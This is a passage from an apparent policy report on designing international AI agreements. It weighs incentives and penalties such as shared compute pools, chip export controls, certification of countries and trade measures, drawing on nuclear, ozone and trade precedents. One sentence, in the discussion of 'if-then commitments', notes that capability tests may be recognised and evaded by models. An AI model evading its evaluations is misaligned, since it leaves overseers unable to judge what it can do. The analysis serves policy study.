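Paying for compliance did not prevent all cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery became public and Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers.

In Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2020. By the OECD's count, they reached $83 billion in 2020 and $116 billion in 2022. The argument about what counted did more harm than the delay. The pledge covered public and private money from almost any source, and donors reported their own contributions without agreed accounting rules. Loans made up 69% of the public money in 2022. Oxfam counts only the benefit a borrower gets from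 a loan's below-market terms, not the full loan, and discounts projects with a weak link to climate. It estimated the true value of climate finance that year at no more than $35 billion.

At the 2024 climate talks in Baku, governments set a new target of $300 billion a year by 2035 in climate finance for developing countries. Those countries had asked for $1.3 trillion a year, and India's delegate called the result an optical illusion.

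Donors under the Montreal Protocol agreed to pay specific costs that recipient countries helped to define, whereas climate donors announced a total and then did their own accounting. The Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and it had a much smaller problem to pay for. The Multilateral Fund's current budget is about $320 million a year, and the new climate finance target is more than 900 times as large. Better rules would have reduced the distrust over climate finance, but the money would still have been hard to raise.

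### Special treatment in trade

The WTO offers developing countries "special and differential treatment", which means longer deadlines, lighter obligations and technical help. Its rules on patents and copyright, for instance, applied to rich countries from 1996 and to most developing ones from 2000, while the poorest have until 2034 to comply.

The other members give up little by granting a longer deadline, and they have kept extending this one. Help costs money and is less dependable. The WTO trained 31% fewer officials in 2025 than the year before, and funding for its assistance was at its lowest in 25 years, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Report Highlights Strong Technical Assistance Delivery Despite Funding Constraints in 2025*.

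WTO members decide for themselves whether they are developing countries. China kept the label after becoming the world's largest exporter of goods, which caused lasting resentment in Washington. In September 2025, China said it would not seek special treatment in new negotiations. The Montreal Protocol's threshold of 0.3 kg per person avoided much of this argument because anyone could measure it. An AI agreement could use a similar measure, such as a country's share of the world's advanced chips.

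The customs agreement that India held up in 2014 has the most useful design for AI. Each developing country lists the measures it can apply at once, those it needs more time to apply, and those it also needs help with. It doesn't have to apply a measure from the last list until it has acquired the capacity. An AI treaty could treat incident reporting and data centre inspections the same way, so that a government with few computer security experts would not be in breach as soon as the treaty took effect.

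### How unequal AI is

Countries other than the United States and China together have only 10% of the computing power in the largest known clusters, the UN Panel reported. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Stanford's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from Europe.

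AI specialists are more widely spread than chips, but they often lack computing power. The UN Development Programme has estimated that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have access to the computing power they need. Training more specialists would do little for those who lack it.

Many governments have also been absent when others wrote the rules. In 2024, a UN advisory body examined seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries took part in none, while seven rich countries took part in all. Far more countries attended the Global Dialogue in 2026, but the Dialogue can't make rules. The network of national testing institutes does agree on methods, but Kenya is its only African member.

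Countries without frontier developers differ in what they need and what they can promise in return. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can pay for large data centres and mainly need permission to import chips. In return, they could agree to let inspectors into data centres big enough to train a frontier model. Malawi would first need reliable electricity. It has no frontier training to restrain, so it could offer little beyond its vote and some reporting.

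### What is on offer in 2026

**China and WAICO.** WAICO's founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries, as Stan reports. At the conference where WAICO opened, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. He also promised cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to China Economic Review. The promises are China's, and nothing in the published reports ties them to WAICO membership. The training places average 1,000 a year, or seven or eight a year for each of the 134 countries in the main developing-country bloc.

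China asks for little in return. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) cites commitments to consultation, joint contribution and shared benefit, but no limit on what members may build. This makes WAICO easy to join, and means that, at least so far, it offers access without requiring restraint.

The United States came closest to an explicit bargain in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three groups by access to advanced chips. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes these as close allies with almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargo that got no chips, and a large group in between. A country in the middle group could buy about 50,000 advanced chips over roughly two years, or twice as many if its government signed an agreement on technology security. The Trump administration withdrew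 the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export American AI as complete packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Companies form consortia and propose deals, which the government can support with loans and diplomacy. The order is meant to spread American technology and reduce dependence on rivals' products. The buyer's main obligations concern security and export controls. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended offering useful applications abroad to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". Buyers may realise that they would then keep buying American AI rather than build their own frontier compute.

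American diplomacy has brought some wealthy, ambitious countries into an American-led AI framework. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) notes that Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. The framework has much less to offer a country that cannot pay.

In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI to build basic capacity in developing countries, with a target of $3 billion from voluntary contributions. This is about three times the Multilateral Fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 and a hundredth of the new yearly climate target, so donors could plausibly raise it. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a single framework agreement that would link governance to equitable access. So far governments have kept the two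 separate, and a country could refuse to report an incident without losing money from the fund.

**A joint laboratory.** European countries founded CERN in 1954 to share equipment that none could afford alone. Each member state has one vote. Chatham House sets out the case for a similar AI laboratory that would do safety research, give researchers from countries with little computing power a place to work, and negotiate access to companies' models. Members would partly own the laboratory, which may appeal to governments tired of being recipients.

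The laboratory would face serious difficulties. It might not get the newest models, as Ho and colleagues warned, and if it fell behind it would struggle to attract good people. Chatham House also notes that copying models to a central site could make them less secure. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* advises the UN not to pursue the idea and to concentrate on technical standards and ethics, where it has more expertise. A laboratory could work among a few willing states, but its benefits would probably reach the poorest countries last.

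| Offer | Main benefit | What a recipient has to promise |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO and China's pledges | Training, cooperation centres, applications | Very little |
| American export programme | Chips, data centres and models, at a price | Security and export controls |
| UN Global Fund on AI | Basic capacity, if donors pay | Nothing yet |
| Joint laboratory | Shared research and a vote | A contribution, and secure handling of models |

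None of these offers gives a country better access to AI because it has accepted limits on dangerous development.

### Whether one body can promote and police

If governments wanted to link access to restraint, they would have to decide whether one institution should handle both. Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, consider this question by examining the IAEA, which handles both. According to Hatz, they find AI software harder to monitor than nuclear material and advise against copying any one institution directly.

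The historical case for combining benefits with inspections is fairly strong. Roehrlich argues in *Inspectors for Peace* that the IAEA's dual mandate was pivotal to its legitimacy and success, even though it looked contradictory. The agency was mainly a scientific and technical organisation for its first decade, which meant that many states joined for the benefits before it had much to inspect. States would have been reluctant to join an agency that offered only inspections in 1957, and they would be now. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, describes the IAEA as an instructive precedent for WAICO for this reason.

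Roberts's *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* finds that conflicting goals within the IAEA sometimes delay its use of new inspection tools, and that it isn't clear which goal comes first. Brown and Kaplow's more troubling findings suggest that some of the agency's projects to promote nuclear technology made its inspectors' work harder. The United States dealt with the same conflict at home in 1974, when Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

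A compromise that might work for AI is a single organisation with separately funded aid and inspection departments, in which inspectors could veto an aid project but not the reverse. The aid would still give countries a reason to join, and officials who want to announce a new data centre would not decide whether it was safe. WAICO could in theory grow in this direction, as the IAEA did. But the United States and the Soviet Union both backed the expansion of IAEA inspections, and the United States is not a member of WAICO.

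### Chips for Peace

The most developed proposal for an AI bargain borrows Eisenhower's phrase. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, starts from the fact that the United States and its allies contribute over 90% of the value of the supply chain for advanced chips. They would form a group whose members make three commitments:

- **Safety regulation.** Members hold frontier AI systems in their territory to common standards aimed at catastrophic risks.
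- **Benefit-sharing.** The countries that gain most from frontier AI pay for programmes that spread the gains, above all to members in the Global South.
- **Non-proliferation.** Members coordinate to stop outsiders from developing or obtaining high-risk systems, mainly through control of chips and cloud computing.

The commitments depend on one another because shared benefits compensate members for the cost of regulation, while chip controls stop outsiders from undercutting it. O'Keefe would let each recipient choose among subsidised access to models, reserved computing capacity, help in adapting models to local needs, training and cash. He wants recipients involved from the start, because many in the Global South think the IAEA's aid fell short of its promises and because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. WAICO has since confirmed the concern about China.

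O'Keefe also recognizes that generous benefits can defeat their purpose, because a country that receives chips and model weights keeps both if it leaves the agreement. Benefits therefore have to be large enough to attract members but of little use to a member that breaks its promises. The nuclear record suggests that services meet this test better than assets do.

*Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, by Hatz and a co-author, raises the more basic objection that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade uranium. Nuclear negotiators could trade power stations for a promise not to make bombs because enrichment levels and plutonium stocks gave them a rough way to tell peaceful use from military use. The paper instead suggests "if-then commitments", under which a country can develop AI freely until tests reveal a capability that the parties have agreed is dangerous. This would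 place fewer demands on countries far from the frontier, but it relies on tests that models may be able to recognise and evade.

### The three-month gap

When O'Keefe wrote, a country outside his group could expect to go without frontier AI, but this is no longer true. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale. The open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese, and anyone can download it without promising anything in return.

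Suppose the best closed model would be worth 100 units a year to a country and the free one is worth 90. Access to the closed model then adds only 10 units. If the attached rules take away 15, the country is better off refusing the offer and downloading the free model. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* warns that the nuclear analogy inflates expectations about how far governments can control the spread of models, and the evidence supports it on this point.

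The gap is wider in some areas. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Leading laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released. The supply of free models depends on decisions by a few companies and on the Chinese government's tolerance, and either could change. A government planning ten years ahead might give something up for guaranteed access. But negotiators would be unwise to base a treaty on the hope that open models will fall behind.

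*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. Restrictions would also deprive many poor countries of the most useful AI they can get.

### What could still be offered

A country needs more than model weights, and open models have made some of the other resources more valuable. A ministry that downloads a frontier-scale model still needs a data centre to run it.

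*The Open-Weight Paradox* therefore proposes shared pools of computing power under international rules. A member that broke the rules would first have to correct the problem and accept closer monitoring, and could lose access after serious or repeated violations. Access to a pool is easier to withdraw than chips that have already been shipped, and the pool's operators can see roughly how members are using it. The cost is within reason. If an hour on an H100 chip costs $2, the $3 billion that Guterres asked for would buy 1.5 billion chip-hours, enough to keep about 1,300 chips running for a year in each of 130 countries. That is far too few to train a frontier model but enough to run useful services in hospitals and schools and to adapt open models to local languages.

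In the earlier example, adding computing power worth 20 units would raise the value of the offer from 10 to 30, so a country that would lose 15 by following the rules would have a reason to sign.

Early access to closed models is worth more for defence than for most other uses. A farm advice service loses little by waiting three months for a free model of similar quality, but a bank or a power company could use those months to find and repair weaknesses before criminals can download a model that finds them too. Developers could host the models on their own servers and give members' security teams access without handing over the weights.

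Governments with good testing institutes could also share their results. Most states can't assess a frontier model, and the institutes could easily pass on a reliable account of what a popular open model will do when misused. Incident warnings would be just as easy to share. Seats on the committee that spends the money would also be easy to offer, and developing countries held half the seats on the equivalent committee under the Montreal Protocol.

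The promises members make in return for access should depend on how much computing power they have. Countries with few chips could agree to report incidents and stop unregistered large data centres from opening on their territory. Countries that host large clusters would accept inspections as well. Asking every member to accept the full set of rules would drive away states whose restraint makes no difference yet.

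Any such conditions will be weak while rival suppliers offer similar goods without them. Nuclear exporters had this problem too. In 1978 the United States began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, including those that other countries had supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of the main exporters, did not adopt the same condition until 1992. For AI, American and Chinese suppliers would have to agree on minimum conditions for buyers, such as incident reporting and basic security for large data centres.

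## Penalties: trade restrictions, clubs and dispute rulings

Offers attract only the countries that want them, so agreements that ask for real restraint have often added a penalty. Enforcement was the only design feature that Hoffman's team could link to better results. Some penalties fall on states that refuse to join, and others on members that break the rules.

### Montreal's ban on trade with outsiders

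From 1 January 1990, Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol required every party to ban imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members (UNEP, *Article 4*). The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) reports that the restrictions expanded in 1993 to cover exports of the chemicals to non-members and imports of six kinds of product that contained the chemicals, including refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosols.

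The treaty also threatened a much wider ban on goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them. Factories used the chemicals as solvents to clean circuit boards, so the ban could have covered much of the world's electronics. In 1993 the technical panel advised against it because traces were very expensive to detect in some products and impossible to detect in others.

South Korea is the best evidence that the restrictions drove membership. Its production of the chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, so it could probably have supplied itself, and it expected giving up the chemicals to cost far more than it would receive in aid. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, mostly to countries that were joining the treaty. Korea joined in 1992, a year before the panel concluded that a ban on such goods would not work, so the threat of a ban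 seems to have been enough.

Other countries' reasons for joining are harder to determine. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined until the parties created the Multilateral Fund in 1990, although the trade ban was already in force. Once the fund had brought in China and India, the market outside the treaty was so small that almost every other country had a reason to join. The OECD considers it impossible to separate the effect of the ban from that of the fund, and the sequence suggests that neither would have been enough alone.

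The penalty depended more on behaviour than on membership. A non-member that could show it was meeting the limits was exempt from the ban, and a member that refused an amendment was treated as a non-member for the chemicals the amendment covered. The parties were more lenient with one another. In 1997 they agreed to license all trade in the chemicals, but rejected a proposal to cut off members that failed to do so.

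### How large a penalty has to be

In the earlier example of a hundred identical states, based on Barrett's model, a state that exercises restraint loses *c* = 10 and gives every state, including itself, *b* = 3. If all hundred have joined, a state that leaves saves 10 but loses the 3 from its own restraint, for a net gain of *c* − *b* = 7. A trade loss above 7 therefore keeps it in. This penalty can be small compared with the 290 that each state gets from the full agreement, and no state has to impose it if every state believes the threat.

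Reaching full membership is harder, because a trade ban hurts members as well as outsiders. Suppose each of 100 states has trade worth 14, spread evenly over the other 99, and members stop trading with outsiders. The table shows the choice facing one more state deciding whether to join.

| Other states already in | Cost of staying out (lost trade with members) | Cost of joining (7, plus lost trade with outsiders) | Better choice |
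|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 14.0 | 7.0 | Join |
| 80 | 11.3 | 9.7 | Join |
| 70 | 9.9 | 11.1 | Stay out |
| 30 | 4.2 | 16.8 | Stay out |

The tipping point is 75 states. Below it the ban drives members away, and above it everybody joins. Montreal's founders started from a better position because they made most of the chemicals, so an outsider lost its suppliers while the members lost only some customers. The makers of advanced AI chips are in a similar position today.

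### Nordhaus's climate club

In theory, a tariff can penalize other countries without hurting the country that imposes it. A large importer that taxes foreign goods pushes down the price that foreign sellers receive, so a small tariff can leave the importer better off. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) bases a proposal on this effect. Each member would maintain a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

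Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and used estimates of each region's output, trade, cost of cutting emissions and losses from climate change. He then tested 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10%. For each version, his program searched for a coalition that no group of regions would benefit from joining or leaving.

The American figures show how the model works at an agreed price of $25 a tonne. Joining would cost the United States an extra $11.6 billion a year in emissions cuts and spare it $3.4 billion in climate damage, so without a penalty it would be $8.2 billion better off outside. This $8.2 billion corresponds to the 7 in the example above. With a 2% tariff and every other region in the club, staying out would cost it $10 billion in trade, so it would join by a narrow margin.

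| Carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if every region joins | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Every region joins at a tariff of about 2% |
| $25 | 18% | Every region joins at a tariff of about 2% |
| $50 | 36% | Over 90% of the possible benefit at 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

In Nordhaus's model, no region joined at any carbon price without a tariff. When he started the model without penalties and with a coalition of the industrial countries that had accepted targets at Kyoto, the coalition dissolved every time.

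The failure at $100 matters most for AI. The cost of taking part rises steeply as an agreement becomes more ambitious, but the damage from a given tariff stays the same. A penalty large enough to make governments require safety tests could be far too small to make one of them give up a lead in AI.

Nordhaus's model also depends on governments amending trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. In his example with a 4% tariff and only the rich countries as other members, trade effects make joining worth $52 billion to the United States. About $37 billion of this would come from taxing imports from outsiders, who could take much of it away with tariffs of their own. In April 2025, the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100% within days. Nordhaus calls his results an extended example and warns that such a club could damage the trading system.

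### Europe's carbon border charge

No government has tried a uniform tariff on climate free-riders, but the EU has a narrower measure, the carbon border adjustment mechanism. It charges importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen for the emissions from producing those goods, at roughly the carbon price that European producers face. Importers began reporting these emissions in 2023. The charge applies to goods imported since January 2026 and will reach its full level in 2034.

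Nordhaus expected little from charges like this, because they apply only to the emissions in traded goods. The United States exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so a European charge would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

The European design is more persuasive than his argument implies because an importer can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. A government whose factories export to Europe can therefore let Brussels collect the money or introduce its own carbon price and keep the revenue. Turkey adopted a law for a carbon market in 2025, and China extended its market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year. The German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk credits the charge with moving states around the world to act (*CBAM als Wendepunkt*, 2026). The charge probably influenced the timing, but China had been planning to extend its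 market for years.

The charge has not produced a club. The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) says that India and South Africa have repeatedly objected that the EU imposed it on them without agreement, and that many see it as unfair to countries trying to industrialise. Russia began a WTO case against it in May 2025. In November 2026, Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) warned of a new conflict at that month's climate conference. The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) announced that EU governments and parliament had reached a provisional deal on 1 December to strengthen the charge. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that it will also cover more.

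The lesson for AI is that a country or bloc with a large market can set conditions without waiting for a treaty, but it has to expect anger from countries that had no part in writing them.

### A trade dispute from complaint to retaliation

When a member breaks rules it has already accepted, the WTO can rule against it and permit the injured member to retaliate, up to the value of the harm. The WTO cannot fine anyone or order a government to change a law. A dispute between Canada and the United States over meat labels went through every stage of this process.

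| Stage | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | December 2008 | Canada complained about an American law that made shops label meat with the country where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The two sides have 60 days to settle before the complainant can ask for a panel. |
| Panel | November 2009 to November 2011 | Three panellists found that the labels discriminated against foreign livestock. |
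| Appeal | June 2012 | The Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, upheld this finding. |
| Time to comply | Until May 2013 | The United States revised the labels, and Canada said they were now worse. |
| Second panel and appeal | October 2014 and May 2015 | The United States lost both. |
| Retaliation | December 2015 | Arbitrators set a limit of about $1 billion a year for Canada and Mexico, which had brought its own case. |

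Eleven days after the arbitrators' decision, Congress repealed the labels for beef and pork. Canada and Mexico never had to impose the tariffs.

The United States could not veto any of this, because under WTO rules a ruling takes effect unless every member opposes it, including the one that won. But the process is too slow for a dispute about frontier AI. This case took seven years, and nobody compensated Canadian farmers for the sales they had lost by then.

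WTO officials usually put compliance with rulings at about 90%. William Davey, who once ran its legal affairs division, counted successful implementation in 83% of cases in the WTO's first ten years. Both figures are impressive for a system without police, even if some compliance came late and some disputes were minor.

Retaliation works less well for small countries. Antigua and Barbuda, with about 100,000 people, won a case against American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to suspend $21 million a year in obligations to protect American copyrights and patents. The sum was too small to put much pressure on the United States, which kept its restrictions.

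### A court without judges

The Appellate Body is meant to have seven members, three of whom hear each case. Members serve four-year terms, and every appointment needs consensus, so the United States could block appointments even though it could not block a ruling.

American complaints about the court go back well before Donald Trump. Officials of both parties said it invented obligations that governments had never accepted, treated its own rulings as binding precedent and missed its 90-day deadline. The Obama administration refused to reappoint a South Korean judge in 2016. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment, and when two terms ended on 10 December 2019, only one judge remained. The Biden administration continued the policy. About 130 members have repeatedly proposed filling the seats at monthly meetings. WTO members missed their own 2024 deadline for restoring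 a working system, and as of December 2026 the court still has no judges.

WTO panels still hear cases, but a government that loses can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal, and the panel's ruling then has no legal force. Losing parties have done this around thirty times. Indonesia did so in December 2022, after the EU won a case against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore.

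The EU, China, Canada and others set up a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body in 2020, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members agree to take appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators and to accept the result. By mid-2025 it covered 57 WTO members, counting each EU state, and more than half of world trade. It had produced only two awards by then, partly because members that can no longer escape a ruling have more reason to settle. The United States is not a member, so the arrangement would not help with a dispute between it and China.

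A dispute system for AI would face the same danger. If the leading states can withhold its judges, budget or evidence, they can disable it when it rules against them. Negotiators could reduce the risk by letting a majority fill vacancies, or by keeping judges in office until their successors arrive, but a powerful state could still ignore the rulings.

### The security exception

Even a working court might have little power over trade in AI chips, because GATT allows a government to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain situations. These include wars, other emergencies in international relations, and trade that supplies armed forces.

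The United States reads this to mean that each government judges for itself, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019 a panel on Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit held that it could check whether an emergency existed. It found that one did and ruled for Russia. In December 2022 other panels ruled against the American tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no such emergency. The United States denied that the WTO could review its security decisions and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case.

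Three days after the steel rulings, China challenged the American controls on chips. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security, and by late 2025 the case had not gone beyond consultations. The American legal position is much stronger for chips than for steel, since advanced chips plainly have military uses. But a government that accepts no review of its security claims can also use the security exception to protect an ordinary industry.

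Penalties in an AI treaty would raise the same legal problem. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) think trade law would probably allow restrictions on trade in unsafe AI. Besides the security exception, it permits measures necessary to protect life or health. A panel would weigh the importance of the aim, how far the measure serves it, how much trade it restricts and whether a less restrictive measure would work. A standard that many governments had agreed on would help on most of these points. Nordhaus thought it unwise to try to fit his tariff into existing law and wanted the law changed. The cases differ because a ban on unsafe AI would target the dangerous product itself, while his tariff would also apply to goods such as shoes and furniture.

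### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. To be certified, a country would need laws that meet a minimum standard and a regulator able to enforce them, for example by licensing the training and release of frontier models. Members would refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries and refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

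Aviation already works somewhat like this. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets safety standards, and national authorities enforce them at their own borders. The American aviation regulator checks whether other governments supervise their airlines properly. It downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until it restored the rating in September 2023.

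The other model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks treat those countries as risky even where no law requires it. The United Arab Emirates went on the "grey list" in March 2022, tightened its supervision and came off in February 2024. It now hosts large AI data centres, so it's a good example of a country where a certification scheme might work.

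The proposal cites a fall in civil aviation accidents worldwide from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers by then. It also cites a rise in the share of countries complying with the task force's recommendations, from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Better aircraft explain much of the fall in accidents, and the compliance figure does not show how much money criminals launder, which nobody knows. Still, both bodies got governments to change their rules without any power to punish them directly.

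Under the scheme, national regulators would deal with the companies, so an international inspector would never need to see a laboratory's secrets. Members might also have to write the trade restrictions into their own laws before they could be certified. Penalties usually fail because each government hopes another will impose them, but here they would follow automatically unless governments organised to stop them. Such an agreement is harder to launch, however, and Trager and colleagues admit that if one important market left, many other members could follow.

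The import ban has the same weakness as Montreal's abandoned ban on electronics. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer in an uncertified country used a forbidden model to design a pump. The ban could work for AI that a foreign company sells directly, such as a paid service running on its own servers, but it would do little about a model that anyone can download or AI used somewhere in a long supply chain.

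The scheme also covers only civilian AI, not systems that a government builds for its armed forces or intelligence services. A state could avoid the rules by moving its most advanced project into the defence ministry.

### Chips as the penalty

Border officials can recognise a chip, so export controls are more practical than import bans. Belfield would back his proposed International AI Agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would stop selling large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. He takes the idea from the NPT, whose members may export nuclear material and equipment only under safeguards.

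The agreement would develop in four phases:

1. Manufacturers give each advanced chip a unique identity, and a registry records who owns it.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for the chips in its possession, and auditors make random checks for smuggling.
3. New chips carry security features, which might confirm their location or limit how many of them can work together.
4. Members withhold chips from countries that do not take part in the agency or fail its checks.

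Few states would have to agree to the controls, because the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Most of the chip industry would be unaffected, since the controlled chips make up about one in 400,000 of all chips. Even a country that had stockpiled them would soon fall behind without new deliveries, because chips go out of date within a few years.

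Belfield acknowledges that controls reward smuggling, encourage rivals to build their own chips and push researchers to find methods that need less computing power. He also acknowledges that the agreement, like the NPT, would divide the world into countries that may have a technology and countries that must ask for it. He answers the objection that it would antagonise China by pointing out that China could not buy the best chips on any terms when he wrote in 2024, whereas the agreement would give it a way to qualify for them.

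The United States imposed those controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Since then it has used them mainly to bargain over trade. In April 2025 it stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet the earlier rules, and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. He did not ask for any limit on the models Chinese developers would train.

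By the Beijing summit in May 2026, Washington had approved H200 sales, but the Chinese government was holding them up. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes a dispute inside China. Its AI companies wanted the chips, especially for work that Chinese chips could not yet do well, while security officials feared a new dependence on American technology. The United States tightened its restrictions again in November, a few days before the Shenzhen summit.

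American chip restrictions have a poor record as a penalty. A country that might change its behaviour to get chips needs to know what it must do to get them, but the American conditions have changed with the state of the trade talks. Washington also gains little by threatening to withhold chips that China is reluctant to buy.

### Whether Chinese chips and models blunt the penalty

The strength of the penalty for a third country depends on how much of the loss another supplier can replace. Suppose a country would gain 7 units by leaving an agreement but lose 12 by losing access to American chips, so it would stay. If Chinese chips could replace half of that loss, the penalty would fall to 6, and the country would leave.

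So far Chinese chips probably replace less than that for frontier training. In 2024 Belfield thought Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away, and Chinese companies' wish to buy the H200 suggests the gap had not closed by 2026. China's much smaller share of the world's AI computing power is also consistent with this. But a country that only wants to run AI services needs fewer and less advanced chips, so China could become a serious alternative supplier for that purpose much sooner.

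Cutting a country off from American models is already a weak threat, because it can download a Chinese model that is nearly as good. Export controls may still have kept Chinese developers from gaining a lead, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

The penalty would recover most of its strength if China joined in imposing it, because a country cut off from both American and Chinese chips would have almost no other supplier. An agreement that uses chips to restrain third countries will therefore need China's cooperation as a supplier over time, even if its designers see China only as a target.

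### Who would punish Washington or Beijing

Penalties have worked best on countries that depend on a market or a supplier they do not control. Korea needed customers for its electronics, and the Emirates needed foreign banks. Much of the world depends on the United States and China as markets and suppliers, and both are powerful enough to harm a country that penalizes them.

Evaluators for the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, criticised the United States in 2016 for letting people hide behind anonymous companies, but the United States never went on the grey list. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the task force suspended Russia's membership but did not blacklist it, despite Ukraine's request.

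America's allies control some things it needs. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the chips themselves. But neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan is likely to threaten America, because both rely on it for their defence.

Access to its market gives the EU more usable leverage. Under the AI Act it can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, wherever the company is based. This gives American and Chinese developers a reason to make the models they sell in Europe safer, but it does not affect models that a laboratory uses only internally. Europe also risks retaliation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, so chip restrictions can also deter the regulation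 they are supposed to support.

The penalty that third countries would need to impose to deter cheating depends on how much a lead is worth. In the earlier example of two leading states, a leader that cheated gained only 2 a year until the other found out, and a modest penalty could cancel that. If cheating also brought a lead worth 20, the penalty would have to exceed 22. Both governments talk about AI as though the second case were closer to the truth.

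The remaining option is for the United States and China to penalize each other. The United States can withhold chips, and in 2025 China showed that it could withhold rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many other products. Each threat was serious enough to bring the other side to a truce that autumn, in which China suspended some of its controls until November 2026. The same threats could in principle help enforce an agreement on AI. But both governments already use them to maintain the trade truce, and either one would have to risk that truce to punish a breach of AI rules.

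## Limits agreed between rival powers

No third country is likely to force the United States or China to limit frontier AI, so any limits depend on what the two will accept from each other. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with nuclear weapons. They failed to agree in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, but from 1963 they reached a series of agreements.

### The Baruch Plan

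Early in 1946 Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked a panel of advisers how countries could use atomic energy without racing to build bombs. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity agency, chaired the panel, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer contributed many of its ideas. The panel concluded that inspection alone would fail. If every country ran its own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to judge what each one was for, and a government could switch a lawful plant to making bombs at any time.

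The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant in national hands would be a breach, so inspectors would not have to guess at intentions. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would be alerted and would still have plants on theirs. The report did not include immediate punishments. According to a history by the Los Alamos National Laboratory, it relied on openness and on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union.

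President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present the idea at the UN. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," Baruch told delegates on 14 June 1946 (quoted in Williams, 2005). His plan kept the authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs, of which it had about nine, only after the controls were working.

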